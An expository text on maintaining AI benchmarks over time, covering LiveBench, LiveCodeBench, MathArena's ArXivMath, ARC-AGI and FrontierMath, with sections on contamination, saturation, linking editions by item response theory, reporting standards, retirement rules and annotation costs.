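*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) is a test of 1,000 questions based on recent mathematics competitions, research papers, news articles and datasets. The team planned to replace about a sixth of the questions each month, renewing the whole test every six months. New questions stay private for a month. The team replaces the oldest and easiest tasks first and aims for the best models to score between 30% and 70% on each task, the range that best separates models.

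By November 2024, about five months after the release, the team had completed two updates, adding 90 questions in the first and replacing 132 in the second. The rankings before and after each update correlated above 0.997, but this is weak evidence that a full replacement would leave the ranking unchanged, because at least 868 questions stayed the same each time.

To limit costs, White and colleagues keep at most 50 models on the LiveBench leaderboard, usually about two from each family. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record scores, lists 21 LiveBench tasks in seven categories, up from 18 in six. Although the test is fresh, the saturation index showed that its leading models were tied at about 79% by the end of 2025.

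### LiveCodeBench

LiveCodeBench collects programming contest problems and records the date of each one. An evaluator can then test a model only on problems that appeared after the model's training data ended.

The dates also help detect contamination. White and colleagues cite studies in which models did much worse on problems from Codeforces, a contest website, that appeared after their training data ended. On older problems, the models' success rose with the number of times a problem appeared on GitHub. A drop could also mean that recent contests were harder. If so, all models should do worse from the same date, whereas contamination should make each model do worse from the date its own training data ends.

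According to systems-analysis.ru's *LiveCodeBench*, the newest version of the benchmark as of July 2026 had no problems from after April 2025. For a model trained on later data, none of the problems are new, so the benchmark works like a fixed test.

The benchmark has also become too easy. *LiveCodeBench* (2026), from the testing company Vals AI, lists Claude Fable 5.1 first with 90.5% and Gemini 3.7 Flash fifth with 88.7%. On about 1,000 problems, that gap is only 1.4 standard errors. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models but keeps the old results online.

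### MathArena

*MathArena* (2025) tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions held that year. It compared the results with those on older competitions and found strong signs that models had been trained on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American high-school contest. New contests avoided contamination but soon became too easy. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on the 2026 AIME.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes how MathArena moved on to questions from new research papers. For its ArXivMath test, a model looks for papers with a suitable result, writes a question about it and checks that the paper supports the answer, and then a person reviews the question. The team releases an edition each month and retires it after three months.

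Creating an edition costs about $100 in model calls, and reviewing it takes one day. The August 2026 edition had 57 questions, so in an eight-hour day the reviewer would have about eight minutes for each. Running models on the questions can cost more. At the average prices the researchers report, one attempt at 57 problems costs about $61 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $655 with Gemini 4 Argon. The team skipped the July edition because they lacked the money to create it and run the models.

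Dekoninck and colleagues found that models almost always score about the same on editions from before and after their release. They take this as a sign that contamination is limited. But training data usually ends some months before a model's release, so some of the earlier editions may not have been in the training data either.

New questions have not kept the test hard. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.5%, 91.5% and 90.4% on the editions from August to October, even though the team made the questions harder in August. MathArena's test of formal proofs in Lean leaves more room for improvement, with a best score of 47.2%. The team updates it only every three months because writing the formal statements is expensive.

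New questions also don't help if a model can look up the answers during the test. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that a model can get the answers to a benchmark on the day the benchmark is released. MathArena's questions come from public papers, so the team blocks models' internet access but lets them run code.

### Comparing scores from different editions

The open model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 64.2% on the September edition of ArXivMath and 45.7% on the October edition, while GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell by only 1.1 points. The maintainer therefore can't directly compare scores from different editions and needs something that the editions have in common.

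Suppose a test has 300 items and the maintainer replaces the 100 easiest. Model A took the first edition and model B took the second.

| | Right on the 200 shared items | Right on the other 100 items | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, first edition | 100 | 70 | 56.7% |
| Model B, second edition | 120 | 45 | 55.0% |

B scores ten percentage points higher than A on the shared items. B's total is slightly lower than A's because the new items are harder than the ones they replaced.

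Item response theory can put both editions on one scale. A researcher fits each edition separately, which gives every shared item $j$ an old difficulty $b_j^{\text{old}}$ and a new one $b_j^{\text{new}}$. The two scales have different zero points, and if their units are the same, the average difference over the $m$ shared items shows how far apart the zero points are:

$$k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(b_j^{\text{old}} - b_j^{\text{new}}\right)$$

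If the shared items have an average difficulty of 0.9 on the old scale and 0.4 on the new one, $k$ is 0.5. A model with an ability of 1.2 on the new scale then has an ability of 1.7 on the old scale.

This fails if the shared items leak. Newer models would get more of them right, which might lower the items' average difficulty on the new scale from 0.4 to 0.1. That would raise $k$ to 0.8 and make every new model look better than it is. The maintainer should keep some shared items private and stop using any whose difficulty changes much more than the others'.

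Models that take several editions of a test can also link the results. ArXivMath uses new papers each month, so Dekoninck and colleagues fit one set of question difficulties and model abilities to all their results, including those from retired tests. For each current question, they use a model's real score if it attempted the question and a predicted score if it did not. They estimate that o4-mini, the best model in May 2025, would score 17.6% on the current questions, compared with 80.6% for GPT-6.1 Sol. This method needs some older models to remain available. Downloadable models are the safest choice because their developers can't withdraw copies that people already have.

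Changing the grader can also make scores from before and after the change hard to compare. When MathArena replaced its grading program with a language model, it tested the new grader on all earlier editions and found that it gave the right verdict on 99.65% of responses.

### Harder levels

Once models have mastered a kind of task, replacing the items doesn't help, and the maintainer needs harder tasks. The Decoder reported that both earlier ARC-AGI sets were effectively saturated when the third came out in March 2026. According to ARC Prize (2026), game designers made every game in the third set by hand, and 486 people were paid at least $115 each to test them, which comes to about $56,000. Even so, the set stayed hard for only about six months.

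Epoch AI similarly added Tier 4 to FrontierMath's original problems in 2025 and a separate set of open Erdős problems in September 2026.

Designers should release the next level before models saturate the old one. If every model scores near 100% on the old level and near zero on the new one, readers can learn little about how much harder the new level is. Models with middling scores on both levels allow a much better comparison. Even then, the levels may measure different skills, as ARC-AGI's puzzles and games do.

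### What to publish with each score

A reader needs the following information to interpret a score or compare it with a later one:

- **Date and edition.** ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) shows that the human baseline, the maximum score per level and several games all changed on 14 April 2026.
- **Exact model version.** A developer may update a model without changing its name.
- **Harness.** GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3 with one harness but not with another.
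- **Token, tool or money budget.** MathArena at first allowed 20 tool calls on a set of programming problems. When Dekoninck and colleagues raised the limit to 200, DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 25% to 50%.
- **Number of attempts.** GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 FrontierMath problems in each of two runs, but not the same six. Counting a problem as solved if either run succeeded raises the score from 13% to 17%.
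- **Technical failures.** Epoch AI reports that connection errors affected eight of the 48 problems in its Grok 4 run. It generally marked these as wrong, although the model might have solved some of them.
- **Human baseline.** This should include who the people were, how many took part, and what time and tools they had.
- **Confidence interval.** Without one, readers may mistake a chance difference for progress.
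- **Known faulty items.** Anyone can then recalculate the score without them.
- **Funding and access.** This includes payments from the developer of a tested model.

### A retirement rule

The maintainer should decide before the first release when to retire the test, because a maintainer who has spent a year on it may want to keep it going and a developer whose model has just set a record may want to declare it finished. OpenAI, for example, called FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated when it announced GPT-6 Astra's score. The judgment was reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if it had followed a rule published in advance by Epoch AI, the benchmark's maintainer.

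The maintainer of a test that ranks models could retire it when, for two editions in a row, the first- and fifth-best models from the past year are less than 1.96 standard errors apart and the best score is within five points of the maximum that sound items allow. The second condition prevents the maintainer from retiring a test on which models have stalled below that maximum.

A test used to collect model errors needs a different rule, such as a limit of ten annotator hours per confirmed error. If checking a response takes two hours, the test reaches this limit when the best model's error rate falls to 20%. If checking takes six minutes, the test remains useful until the rate falls to 1%, provided the annotators are accurate enough to find such rare errors.

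MathArena's rule of retiring editions after three months limits contamination but does not take difficulty into account. Researchers can still use a retired test to compare smaller models. The maintainer can also publish the test's private items so that outsiders can check the answer key.

### The cost of maintaining 300 items

Suppose a maintainer replaces the oldest 100 items in a 300-item set each quarter, so every item stays for nine months. Consecutive editions share 200 items, but editions three quarters apart share none. Comparing scores from those editions means going through the editions in between, and each step adds some error.

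The table shows the annotator hours for two kinds of task, one taking six minutes and the other two hours. ReaLMistake's annotators needed about six minutes for each response, and GDPval's experts needed slightly less than two hours to judge a professional's work.

| Work | At six minutes each | At two hours each |
|---|---|---|
| Replace 100 items, if every draft is usable | 10 hours | 200 hours |
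| Replace 100 items, if half the drafts are usable | 20 hours | 400 hours |
| Mark one new model's 300 responses by hand | 30 hours | 600 hours |

Marking the responses of five new models by hand each quarter takes 150 hours at six minutes per response and 3,000 hours at two hours per response, far more than replacing the items takes. A reliable automatic grader would therefore save more time than replacing items less often.

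Replacing items takes more annotator time as models improve, because the models solve more of the drafts. Let $t$ be the hours annotators spend on each draft, and $y$ the share of drafts that are sound and that at least one leading model fails. Keeping the old design for another year requires 400 usable items, which take $400t/y$ hours to produce.

A new design requires 300 items at the start and 100 in each of the next three quarters, or 600 in all. It also has a fixed cost of $D$ hours for pilots, instructions, annotator training and a human baseline. If a share $y'$ of its drafts is usable, the two options cost the same when

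$$\frac{400t}{y} = D + \frac{600t}{y'}$$

Suppose the new design requires 300 hours of fixed work and half of its drafts are usable. At six minutes per draft, it takes 420 hours in its first year, which is less time than the old design takes if fewer than about 10% of the old design's drafts are usable. At two hours per draft, the new design takes 2,700 hours, and that threshold rises to about 30%.

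Doubling the fixed time to 600 hours lowers these thresholds to about 6% and 27%. The assumption that half of the new drafts are usable matters more when each draft takes two hours. If only a quarter are usable, the threshold falls from 30% to 16%. The maintainer should therefore pilot the new design before giving up the old one.
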